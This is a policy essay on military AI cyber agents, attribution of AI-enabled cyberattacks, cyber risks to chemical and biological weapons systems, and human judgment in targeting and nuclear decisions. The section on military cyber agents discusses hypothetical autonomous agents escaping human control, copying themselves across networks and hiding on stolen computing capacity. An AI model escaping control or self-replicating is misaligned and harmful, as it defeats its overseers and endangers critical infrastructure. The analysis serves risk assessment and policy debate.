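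One reason to treat cyber tools separately is that a "geographic area" means little on a network. Another is that a tool may have to change within hours when the target installs an update. The Pentagon must still follow the law of war and review the legality of cyber tools that it intends to use as weapons. Federal law also requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about sensitive military cyber operations, but only afterwards, within 48 hours.

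Those reasons justify a different directive but not the absence of a public one. Classified rules may require a person to approve each target, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. A public policy could set minimum requirements without revealing how any tool works: someone must be able to stop an agent, the agent must keep to authorised targets, and it must not be able to copy itself elsewhere.

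### Military cyber agents and critical infrastructure

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) mainly fear that people would be unable to stop a MAICA, which they define as fully autonomous AI that plans and carries out cyber operations. They point out that a rogue drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, while software has no such limit. Earlier research on catastrophic military AI had concentrated on nuclear and biological weapons, and most ethicists had studied physical autonomous weapons.

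Their argument has four premises:

1. States will soon be able to build these agents.
2. States will want to build them, and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water.
3. An agent that escapes control could copy itself across many networks and be very hard to remove.
4. A ban would not stop states from building them.

The evidence for the first premise is now much stronger. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar had no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they thought the weakest point was an AI's ability to direct a whole operation. The Zero Energy results show that models can now do this in a simulation. Dubber and Lazar also responded to sceptics who considered autonomous systems too fragile for the real world. They replied that networks are easier for software to read than battlefields, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage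 in 2017. The worms are good evidence that code can get out of control, but they also show that this danger does not depend on AI.

Dubber and Lazar give two motives for the second premise. Threatening civilian services can pressure an enemy, and an automatic "cyber dead hand" could retaliate even if an attack destroyed its own country's leadership. They think the dead hand would appeal especially to small states without nuclear weapons.

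The pressure motive is plausible, but a dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and Dubber and Lazar note that a secret flaw loses its value once its owner reveals it. A state could announce that it has an agent without describing it, but its enemies might not believe the threat. A state that expects to lose control of a weapon also has a reason not to build it, since the weapon could damage its own power grid.

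The third premise is the weakest. NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, about a million times as much, and the model needs expensive chips to run. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could spread pieces of itself over many machines. They admit that this would make it slow and unreliable, but call these "engineering hurdles". But copying a large file once is much easier than using someone else's chips for months, because the owner may notice the lost capacity. Smaller models would be easier to hide but are usually less capable. Such an escape is possible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one that could survive a determined search.

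Dubber and Lazar argue that cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and compliance with a ban would be hard to verify. These are good reasons not to rely on a treaty, but they don't justify rejecting one. States could still agree not to build agents that copy themselves without permission. This would serve their own interests, because an escaped agent might spread to the systems of the state that built it.

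The recommendations are more convincing than the prediction because they would help against criminals and ordinary worms even if no military agent ever escapes. Dubber and Lazar urge states not to give such agents to proxy groups. They also urge utilities to separate their networks, keep manual controls and store paper copies of essential records.

### Attribution

The victim of a cyberattack must work out who was responsible before it can punish them. This means tracing the attack to particular machines, then to the people who used them, and then to any government that directed those people. Each step can fail, and the last often depends on secret intelligence that the victim does not want to publish.

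An attack in late November 2026 led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, to take online services down. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, then said he was confirming their use. His office kept to the more cautious statement. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government has not named those responsible, and knowing that they used AI is not enough to identify them.

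AI removes some of the clues that investigators rely on. A group's working hours, language mistakes and coding habits can suggest where its members live, but an AI agent works at all hours, and groups in several countries may use the same model. But an attacker who uses a company's online service leaves records there, which Anthropic used to investigate the 2025 campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no such records.

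Deterrence weakens when a victim is less likely to identify its attacker. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to a state, and a victim that identifies the state can impose a penalty of 30. If the chance of identification is one half, the expected penalty is 15, so the state expects to lose by attacking. If the chance falls to one quarter, the expected penalty is 7.5, and the state expects to gain. The victim could compensate by raising the penalty above 40, but international law requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury.

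False accusations also weaken deterrence. In the earlier case where the chance of identification is one half, if the victim also has a one in five chance of blaming the state when it did nothing, restraint has an expected cost of 6. Attacking then adds only 9 to the state's costs, less than the 10 it gains.

A state is legally responsible for what its army's hackers do, even if they exceed their orders. By the same reasoning, it should be responsible for what its army's AI agent does, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. But if a state gives the agent to a private group, the victim generally has to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation. UN experts have said that states should substantiate their accusations, which is hard to do without revealing intelligence sources.

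Even successful attribution may lead to little enforcement. The United States and Britain blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack about eight months after it spread in June 2017. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia does not hand over its officers for trial. Sanctions and public blame do Russia some harm, though probably much less than the billions of dollars in damage that NotPetya caused.

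Enforcement against AI companies has the same weakness, because a regulator can investigate whether a company's safeguards failed only if someone discovers that an attacker used its model. The company's duty to report an incident also begins only when it knows about the incident. Separate networks, tested backups and manual controls are more dependable because they limit the damage whoever the attacker is.

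## What is at stake if AI-enabled cyberattacks reach chemical or biological weapons systems?

The worst outcome would be a release of poison or disease among people who had no warning. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused such a release, and AI makes only some of the necessary steps easier. Attackers could more easily steal inspection data, set off a false alarm or discredit inspectors than cause a release. Dutch officials say Russian agents have already tried to hack the inspectors.

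In this section, chemical and biological weapons systems include the weapons and the sites, data, inspection systems and warning systems connected with them. Ordinary chemical plants and high-containment laboratories, which work with dangerous pathogens, are related targets because they can hold equally dangerous materials, but they are not weapons systems.

### What remains after the stockpiles

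The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July that the United States had destroyed the last chemical weapon in member states' declared stockpiles. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. That total excludes any weapons a government hid, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty.

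Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme left out a great deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors better access. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have played a part in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

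Syria has destroyed 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions that inspectors have verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). SANA, the Syrian state news agency, reports that inspectors identified more suspicious equipment in early November.

Japan abandoned chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and about 25,000 of the 174,417 declared items had still not been destroyed at the end of January 2026. The current destruction plan ends in 2027. Japan has already missed four deadlines, according to the Chinese delegation quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

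Nobody can give similar figures for biological weapons, because no international body inspects for them. The United States says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny.

| What remains | Could a cyberattack reach it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Old munitions | Hardly: a buried shell has no network connection | Loss of records about where they are |
| Undeclared programmes | Unknown | Theft of weapons knowledge |
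| Inspection data | Yes | Theft, or doubt about the findings |
| Warning systems | Yes, if they use a network | A false or missed alarm |
| Chemical plants | Partly: computers help run them, but physical protections also work | A toxic release |
| High-containment laboratories | Partly: staff still handle most pathogens by hand | Theft of research data |

A hacker is more likely to reach information about chemical or biological weapons than the weapons themselves. That information can be all that is left once the weapons are gone. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders had disappeared. Syrian officials said they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found only parts that may have come from them.

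This left investigators more dependent on documents, interviews and samples, though it was not a cyberattack. Syria handed over more than 50,000 pages in January and another 7,500 in March, and the OPCW scanned them. A thief can copy scans much more easily than boxes of paper. But the OPCW returned the March originals to Syria, so there is a paper version to compare with the scans if anyone suspects tampering.

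### Four kinds of harm

**A toxic release** could kill people within minutes if it involved a fast-acting chemical, or over days or weeks if it involved a pathogen. It is the only one of the four harms that directly injures people, and the hardest to cause.

**Theft of sensitive data** could endanger witnesses and help people who want such weapons. The OPCW interviews former members of Syria's weapons programme, some of whom could face revenge if their names leaked. It also learns business secrets when it inspects chemical industry sites, which it did 200 times in 39 countries in 2025. Companies might cooperate less if they expected hackers to read the results.

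AI makes a stolen archive more useful. A team of Arabic-speaking chemists might need weeks to read 50,000 pages, while a language model could search them in hours. The model would make mistakes, but a thief looking for a few names or places could check its results by hand.

**A false or missed alarm** could cause harm, and a false one could do so even without a chemical or pathogen. Armies use sensors to detect toxic chemicals, and health authorities watch for unusual outbreaks. If a sensor falsely indicated nerve agent at a base during a war, a commander might believe the enemy had used a chemical weapon and retaliate. If a sensor missed a real release, people would stay where they were and breathe it in.

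A false alarm can be slow to correct. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent out a missile warning, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The incident involved neither hacking nor chemical weapons, but 38 minutes would be far too long for a commander deciding whether to retaliate against an apparent chemical or nuclear attack. A second sensor of a different type, on a separate network, would let someone check the first.

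Governments usually have more time to respond to a false report of disease, because doctors can test patients first. A missed outbreak is more dangerous, since treatment for many infections works best when it starts early.

Damage to trust in inspections could last longest. In January 2026, OPCW investigators published a report on a 2016 attack in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chemical cylinder, and concluded that 35 people were injured. If hackers had been inside the OPCW's network during that investigation, the accused government could have claimed that the hackers had altered the evidence, and the OPCW would have had to show that it was unchanged.

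An intruder can therefore discredit a report without altering it. The best protection is evidence from elsewhere. The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories outside its headquarters. If two laboratories independently find the same nerve agent, a break-in at headquarters does not explain their results.

### Bhopal and Sverdlovsk

Two accidents give an idea of how much harm a release could do. Neither involved a cyberattack.

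In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas at night into the crowded neighbourhoods around it. Indian authorities confirmed several thousand deaths, while some estimates exceed 15,000. The government counted more than half a million people injured. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service or inadequate, and most residents had little or no warning.

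In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been in a narrow zone downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. The Soviet Union had helped create the treaty banning biological weapons, but that treaty gave outsiders no right to inspect the site.

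The pesticide plant killed far more people than the weapons laboratory did, so a government that protected only its military sites could overlook a greater danger next to a city.

A cyberattack could do less harm than the two accidents, or more. A leak at a well-maintained plant far from homes might not kill anyone. The Sverdlovsk release was of anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a contagious pathogen could kill many more people. It could also spread to the attacker's own country, which gives most governments a strong reason not to release one.

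### The 2018 and 2017 attacks

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence disrupted a cyber operation by Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, against the OPCW, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* reports that the Dutch caught four alleged agents with specialist hacking equipment near the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

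The Dutch government said the operation was "aimed at undermining" the OPCW. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). Because the Dutch stopped the team, nobody knows whether it would have stolen documents, altered them or only read them.

The OPCW is still a target. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the five months since the council's previous session. That figure is a poor measure of the number of serious attacks because it includes emails caught by spam filters as well as by filters for fraudulent messages. The OPCW also blocked an advanced malware campaign. Arias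 warned that a successful campaign of this kind could take full control of the OPCW's information systems, stop its work or expose confidential information. He did not attribute any of these attempts to AI.

The attack that came closest to a toxic release was at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Hackers put malicious software into a safety system that shuts down equipment when conditions become dangerous. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt. In 2022, the United States announced charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

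The Saudi case is stronger evidence of the hackers' intent than of their ability. They tampered with equipment that existed to protect people, which espionage alone would hardly explain. But that equipment stopped the plant, as it was designed to do when something went wrong. There is no public evidence that the hackers in either case used AI.

### What has to go wrong before many people die

No cyberattack is publicly known to have harmed people by releasing a chemical weapon, an industrial poison or a pathogen. The closest case may be from 2000, when a man tampered with the controls of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. A government or company could have concealed a small toxic release, but hardly one on the scale of Bhopal.

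For a cyberattack to cause mass harm through a release, all of these conditions must hold:

| Condition | Does AI change it? |
|---|---|
| The site holds enough of a dangerous substance | No |
| The attacker gets into the site's network | Yes, AI makes this cheaper and faster |
| The attacker can affect equipment that contains the substance | Somewhat, depending on how engineers designed the site |
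| The attacker can cause a release and not just a shutdown | Probably somewhat, because AI can supply some expertise |
| Physical protections and staff fail to stop the release | Very little |
| The substance reaches many people | No |
| Warning or treatment comes too late | Somewhat, if the attacker also disrupts alarms |

The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks mainly provide evidence about breaking into a network. None of the tests involved a real plant, where operators may notice a problem and close a valve by hand.

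Mass harm requires every condition to hold, so their probabilities multiply. In an invented example, suppose a site holds a dangerous chemical and an attacker has a one in five chance of entering its network. Once inside, the attacker has a one in ten chance of being able to cause a release. Physical protections and staff fail to prevent the release one time in 20, and a release reaches many people one time in three. The chance of mass harm is then one in 3,000. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

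If AI raises the chance that an attacker enters the network to three in five and the chance that they can cause a release to one in five, the overall risk rises sixfold to one in 500. But if the plant adds an independent physical protection that fails one time in ten, the risk falls to one in 5,000, lower than it was before AI.

However, AI also lets an attacker try many more sites. An attacker who tried 100 such sites, each with the extra protection, would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. Regulators therefore need to protect a whole industry, including small companies that no government would consider a likely target.

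The most dependable safeguards address conditions that AI does not change. A company can store less of a dangerous chemical or replace it with a safer one. Engineers can install mechanical protections that no software can switch off. Local authorities can keep new housing away from chemical plants and maintain sirens that work without the plants' networks. These measures would also help in an ordinary accident, which is still more likely than a cyberattack that causes a release.

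A pathogen release from a laboratory is harder to cause through a computer, because people usually handle the samples behind several physical barriers. That protection could weaken if software takes over more of the handling. An expert group that advises the OPCW has studied automated and remote laboratories as part of its work on AI. Laboratories that adopt such equipment should keep physical controls that remote users cannot override.

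### AI advice on making weapons

AI could also lead to chemical or biological harm by helping someone make a weapon. That person would need materials, equipment and practical skill, but would not need to hack anything.

Officials disagree about how far AI has already increased this danger. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a Pentagon official responsible for defence against such weapons, said in October 2026 that AI, automated chemistry and other technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to acquiring and using chemical weapons. Her remarks, reported in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, did not include evidence for the claim. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* was more cautious, warning in November that AI "could"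 change the nature and prevalence of the threat.

The best public evidence on practical skill concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

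Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A gap of one person could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. On growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times.

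Too few participants completed the core tasks for the trial to settle whether AI helped. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete them. At the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

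The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone else use them.

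Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial also provides little evidence about chemistry or about experts, who can spot a model's mistakes more easily, so it does not refute Simmons-Brown's claim.

Weapon-making instructions and cyberattacks on chemical plants need different safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still help someone break into a plant's network, since that request need not mention a chemical. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models lists cyber offence separately from chemical and biological risks. Companies that follow the code should also test these risks together, because an attack on a chemical plant involves both cyber and chemical risks.

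### What the two conventions cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also requires members to declare and destroy the weapons they have. The convention allows toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and some other peaceful uses, but classifies them as chemical weapons if someone intends to use their toxicity to kill or harm people.

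Arias applied this definition in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. He wrote that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. By the same reasoning, a hacker who released gas from a factory to poison a town would be using a chemical weapon, even if the factory held the gas lawfully. A hacker who wanted only to stop production would probably not be using one, because the convention's definition depends on intent.

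The OPCW would have trouble establishing that intent. Its inspectors can identify a chemical in a soil sample, but that does not show who broke into a computer. Its members have also given it a standing mandate to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but not elsewhere. In Ukraine, it has confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot-control agent banned as a method of warfare. Britain has called on it to identify those responsible there too.

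The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological and chemical weapons in war. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use, but without routine inspections, outsiders might have no earlier records to check a government's account against, as happened after the suspicious outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

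Neither convention sets cybersecurity standards for chemical plants or laboratories. The OPCW must protect the confidential information it receives, but national law governs most of the sites. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many chemical manufacturers and research organisations to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The directive excludes public bodies that work mainly on defence or national security, so it may not cover a defence ministry's own laboratory. In the United States, Congress let the main federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants, which included cybersecurity, expire in July 2023.

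### Why Article 56 does not name chemical plants

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on "works or installations containing dangerous forces", even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release those forces and cause severe civilian losses. The word "namely" limits this protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. IHRDA, an African human rights institute, reproduces the article's opening in a case about the war in Congo.

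Delegates drafted the protocol in the 1970s, before the Bhopal gas disaster. Breaching a dam can drown whole towns downstream, and armies had bombed dams and dykes in earlier wars. Delegates discussed adding other sites, such as oil installations, but did not agree to. A short list is easy for a commander to apply, but chemical plants vary widely, from paint factories to sites that could poison a city. Many also make fuel or explosives for armies, so governments were probably reluctant to give up the right to attack them.

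A chemical plant still has the ordinary protections of the law of war, but one that makes explosives for the army may be a lawful target. Suppose a commander expects an attack on such a plant to release a gas that kills 300 residents. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander weighs those deaths against the military advantage. If the target were a dam and the flood would kill as many people, Article 56 would normally forbid the attack without any weighing. Its narrow exceptions mainly cover sites that give regular, significant and direct support to military operations, when an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

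The same rules apply if the attacker uses software. A cyber operation expected to poison people would count as an "attack" even for governments that require physical damage, because it would injure people. Outside armed conflict, Article 56 does not apply.

States could extend the protection without amending the protocol, since Article 56 urges them to make further agreements to protect sites that contain dangerous forces. An agreement that covered every chemical plant would probably fail for the same reasons as before. A narrower one could list plants that hold large amounts of highly toxic gas near cities and forbid cyber operations against their safety systems. An army would lose little under that limit, because it could still disrupt a plant's production without touching the equipment that prevents a leak.

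## Why should humans stay informed in military decisions?

A commander cannot judge whether an attack would be proportionate without knowing something about the target. Four other arguments for keeping people informed are that someone must answer for an attack, people can catch software errors, the delay they add can prevent escalation, and letting a machine choose whom to kill may wrong the people killed. The case is strongest for nuclear weapons and attacks planned in advance, and weakest for missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to act.

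### One commander, two screens

Suppose an army's software recommends bombing a building in a town because a militia may be storing rockets there. A commander must approve or reject the strike.

In one version, the screen shows the building on a map, the label "rocket store" and a score of 0.91. The commander knows the software has done well lately, has no particular reason to doubt it, and approves.

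In the other version, the screen also shows the evidence. A drone filmed men carrying long crates into the building nine days ago, a militia member's phone was nearby on three nights, and an informer mentioned rockets in that street. The screen lists the doubts too. Nobody has filmed the building since, the phone may have been in the flat next door, and a shop on the ground floor sells irrigation pipes, which also come in long crates. The alternatives are to wait 40 minutes for another drone to pass over or to strike after midnight, when the street is usually empty, and the commander orders the drone pass.

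Both versions have a human in the loop, but the commander who saw only the score merely signed off on the software's conclusion. The better-informed commander may still approve the strike, and may still be wrong, but will have judged the evidence. Doing so takes minutes instead of seconds, so it requires a superior who allows the wait.

A score is also easy to misread. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of rocket stores and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other buildings. In a town with 20 rocket stores and 10,000 other buildings, it would flag 18 rocket stores and 100 other buildings, such as homes, shops and schools. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged buildings would be rocket stores, although the software sounds very accurate.

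The commander does not need to know how the model works inside. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) describes such models as black boxes and states that attempts to make them explain themselves reduce their performance. An army can still show the commander facts about the evidence, such as the age of the drone footage and the shop on the ground floor, without making the model explain itself.

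The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would move American rules slightly in this direction. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The monitoring data could help the commander before an attack, depending on what the Pentagon considers adequate, while the records would mostly help investigators afterwards.

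### Legal duties

Additional Protocol I places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software has no legal duties, so people keep these duties even when they rely heavily on software. A commander who does not know why a building is on the target list cannot verify the target or weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. An army that shows its commanders only the software's scores for targets therefore makes it very hard for them to comply with the law.

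However, commanders have always relied on reports they could not check, and the law does not require a person to examine each attack. A commander who checks that a desert is empty of civilians before sending a drone to hunt tanks there may have met these duties in advance.

This objection holds in the desert but not in most towns. The commander's judgment goes out of date as people move, so it covers less of what the drone will encounter when the search is longer, the area is larger or more civilians live there.

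### Someone to answer for the attack

If an attack kills civilians unlawfully, their families can reasonably expect someone to answer for it, and a machine cannot. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in November 2026 that objects cannot "be held accountable when things go wrong", the American news site Common Dreams reported. Because it is unfair to blame a person who could not have known that the attack was wrong, whoever is held responsible must have had the information to decide differently.

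In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire at the wrong location while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. The fire wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could fairly say so because he had heard the evidence and made the choice himself.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people. Both approaches identify who is responsible, but neither guarantees that an operator will see more than a score. An operator who sees only a score may be blamed for a fault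 in the software.

Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge, or in some legal systems recklessly. If each person involved in a decision knew only a small part of the facts, perhaps nobody would be guilty. There is good reason to hold institutions responsible too, and this does not depend on one informed person. A state can compensate victims' families whatever its officers knew, just as an employer may have to pay for an accident that no manager foresaw. It can also punish the general who fielded bad software. But these measures do not fully replace individual guilt.

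### Errors outside the training data

A model learns from past examples, and war keeps producing situations that those examples do not include. People know things the model does not, such as that today is a market day or that last night's shelling closed the main road and diverted buses onto a military route. They therefore make different mistakes than the model does and can catch some of its errors.

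Suppose the software recommends 100 targets and five are wrong. Informed commanders reject three of the five, which reduces wrong strikes to two, but they also reject ten lawful targets. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile in planned bombing, because the army can look at a rejected target again the next day.

The benefit of human review depends on the reviewer having a separate source of information. When American forces hit the girls' school in Minab, Iran, their data reportedly still labelled it as a military facility. An officer who checked the target against the same data would have found nothing wrong, but a recent photograph of the playground might have shown the error.

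Ramos's mistake shows that separate sources can also be wrong when they agree. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting software make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

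The main objection to keeping humans informed in military decisions is that they may catch too few AI errors to make up for the correct recommendations they reject. This depends on how people behave, so reasoning alone cannot settle it.

### Time to prevent escalation

In a crisis, each side acts on incomplete information, and automated systems can react to each other faster than leaders can find out what happened. Suppose a surveillance drone drifts across a border in high wind. The other side's air defence shoots it down, the first side's software locates the launcher and fires at it, and the other side's artillery software fires back. The two countries are now exchanging fire because of an accident, even though each system worked as programmed.

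A pause before returning fire gives officers time to discover a mistake and governments time to talk, but it helps only if officers have enough information to question the system's assessment. An officer who sees only "hostile fire, 0.97" will probably approve the return fire whether the pause lasts ten seconds or ten minutes, but may not if the drone's flight path and the wind speed are also shown.

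Waiting can also make war more likely. A government that fears losing its missiles during a pause may fire them early, or let junior officers launch them. Automatic defence can calm a crisis, because leaders have fewer deaths to avenge when interceptors stop every rocket. The case for delay is therefore much stronger for attack and retaliation than for defence.

### Being killed by a machine's choice

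The moral argument holds that killing is justified only if someone recognises that a human life is at stake and decides that there is sufficient reason to end it. Software cannot do this, so an army that lets software choose human targets wrongs the people it kills, even if the software never makes a mistake and every target is an enemy soldier the army could lawfully attack.

Türk relied on a similar premise when he said that machines cannot understand the value of human life. If the premise is right, having a commander approve a score does not solve the problem, because the commander has hardly considered the target as a human being either.

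But a gunner who fires shells at map coordinates may never learn who was there. Results also matter. If software would kill five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, insisting on human choice means five more deaths. Defenders of the argument can reply that a shell does not choose its victims, but they still have to explain why the wrong of letting software choose them outweighs those five lives. The argument is more convincing as one consideration among several than as an absolute rule. It also doesn't apply to shooting down missiles or drones, because nobody is on board.

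### When people are too slow or too tired

Some defensive systems have to act too quickly for a person to decide. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away and the missile travels a kilometre a second, the crew has 25 seconds. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee that he hoped a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If an officer spent 60 of those seconds studying the evidence, the interceptor might not have enough time to reach the missile.

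This mainly weakens the argument about errors, because nobody can check sources in 25 seconds and wrongly rejecting one real missile could sink the ship. It weakens the arguments about legal duties and accountability much less, because an officer can still make informed decisions before any missile appears. The officer can check the airspace for airliners, set what the system may shoot at, decide when to switch it on, and answer for those choices.

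Rivals may also move faster. Reinhold and colleagues describe an American project to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. If an enemy gun crew can fire and drive away within five minutes, an army that needs 20 minutes will fire at a position the crew has already left. Michael told the subcommittee that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can do.

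Competition on speed is the strongest argument against delay, since a side that pauses alone can lose the battle. But legal duties still apply, and human judgment may not be what takes the time. Suppose a decision must be made within five minutes but currently takes 20, of which 18 are spent passing messages between units. Software could pass those messages in seconds, leaving the commander the same two minutes to think and still meeting the deadline.

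The third objection is that people kill by mistake too. Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't have to protect themselves and don't feel fear or anger. People also commit war crimes deliberately, out of hatred or revenge.

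If machines made fewer deadly mistakes than people, the argument about errors would be much weaker, and anyone making the moral argument would have to justify the extra deaths from relying on people. The argument about accountability would still hold. But the comparison has to include how errors spread, because a flaw in software that 50 units use can cause the same mistake in all 50 on the same day, while a tired officer makes a mistake in one place. A tired officer with good software may also do better than either would alone, and that arrangement keeps a person informed.

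### Nuclear weapons

Governments agree most widely on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and could not be recalled. The best-known near miss happened on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. A new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest".

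Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to begin with far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. He said in later interviews that he had thought the odds of the warning being real were about even. Still, his reasons best illustrate why information matters. The system gave him little more than the commander's score of 0.91, and he judged the warning using knowledge that was not in the system.

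On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not on its own initiate a decision to use these weapons.

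| | What people should control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| France and Britain | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | National policies |
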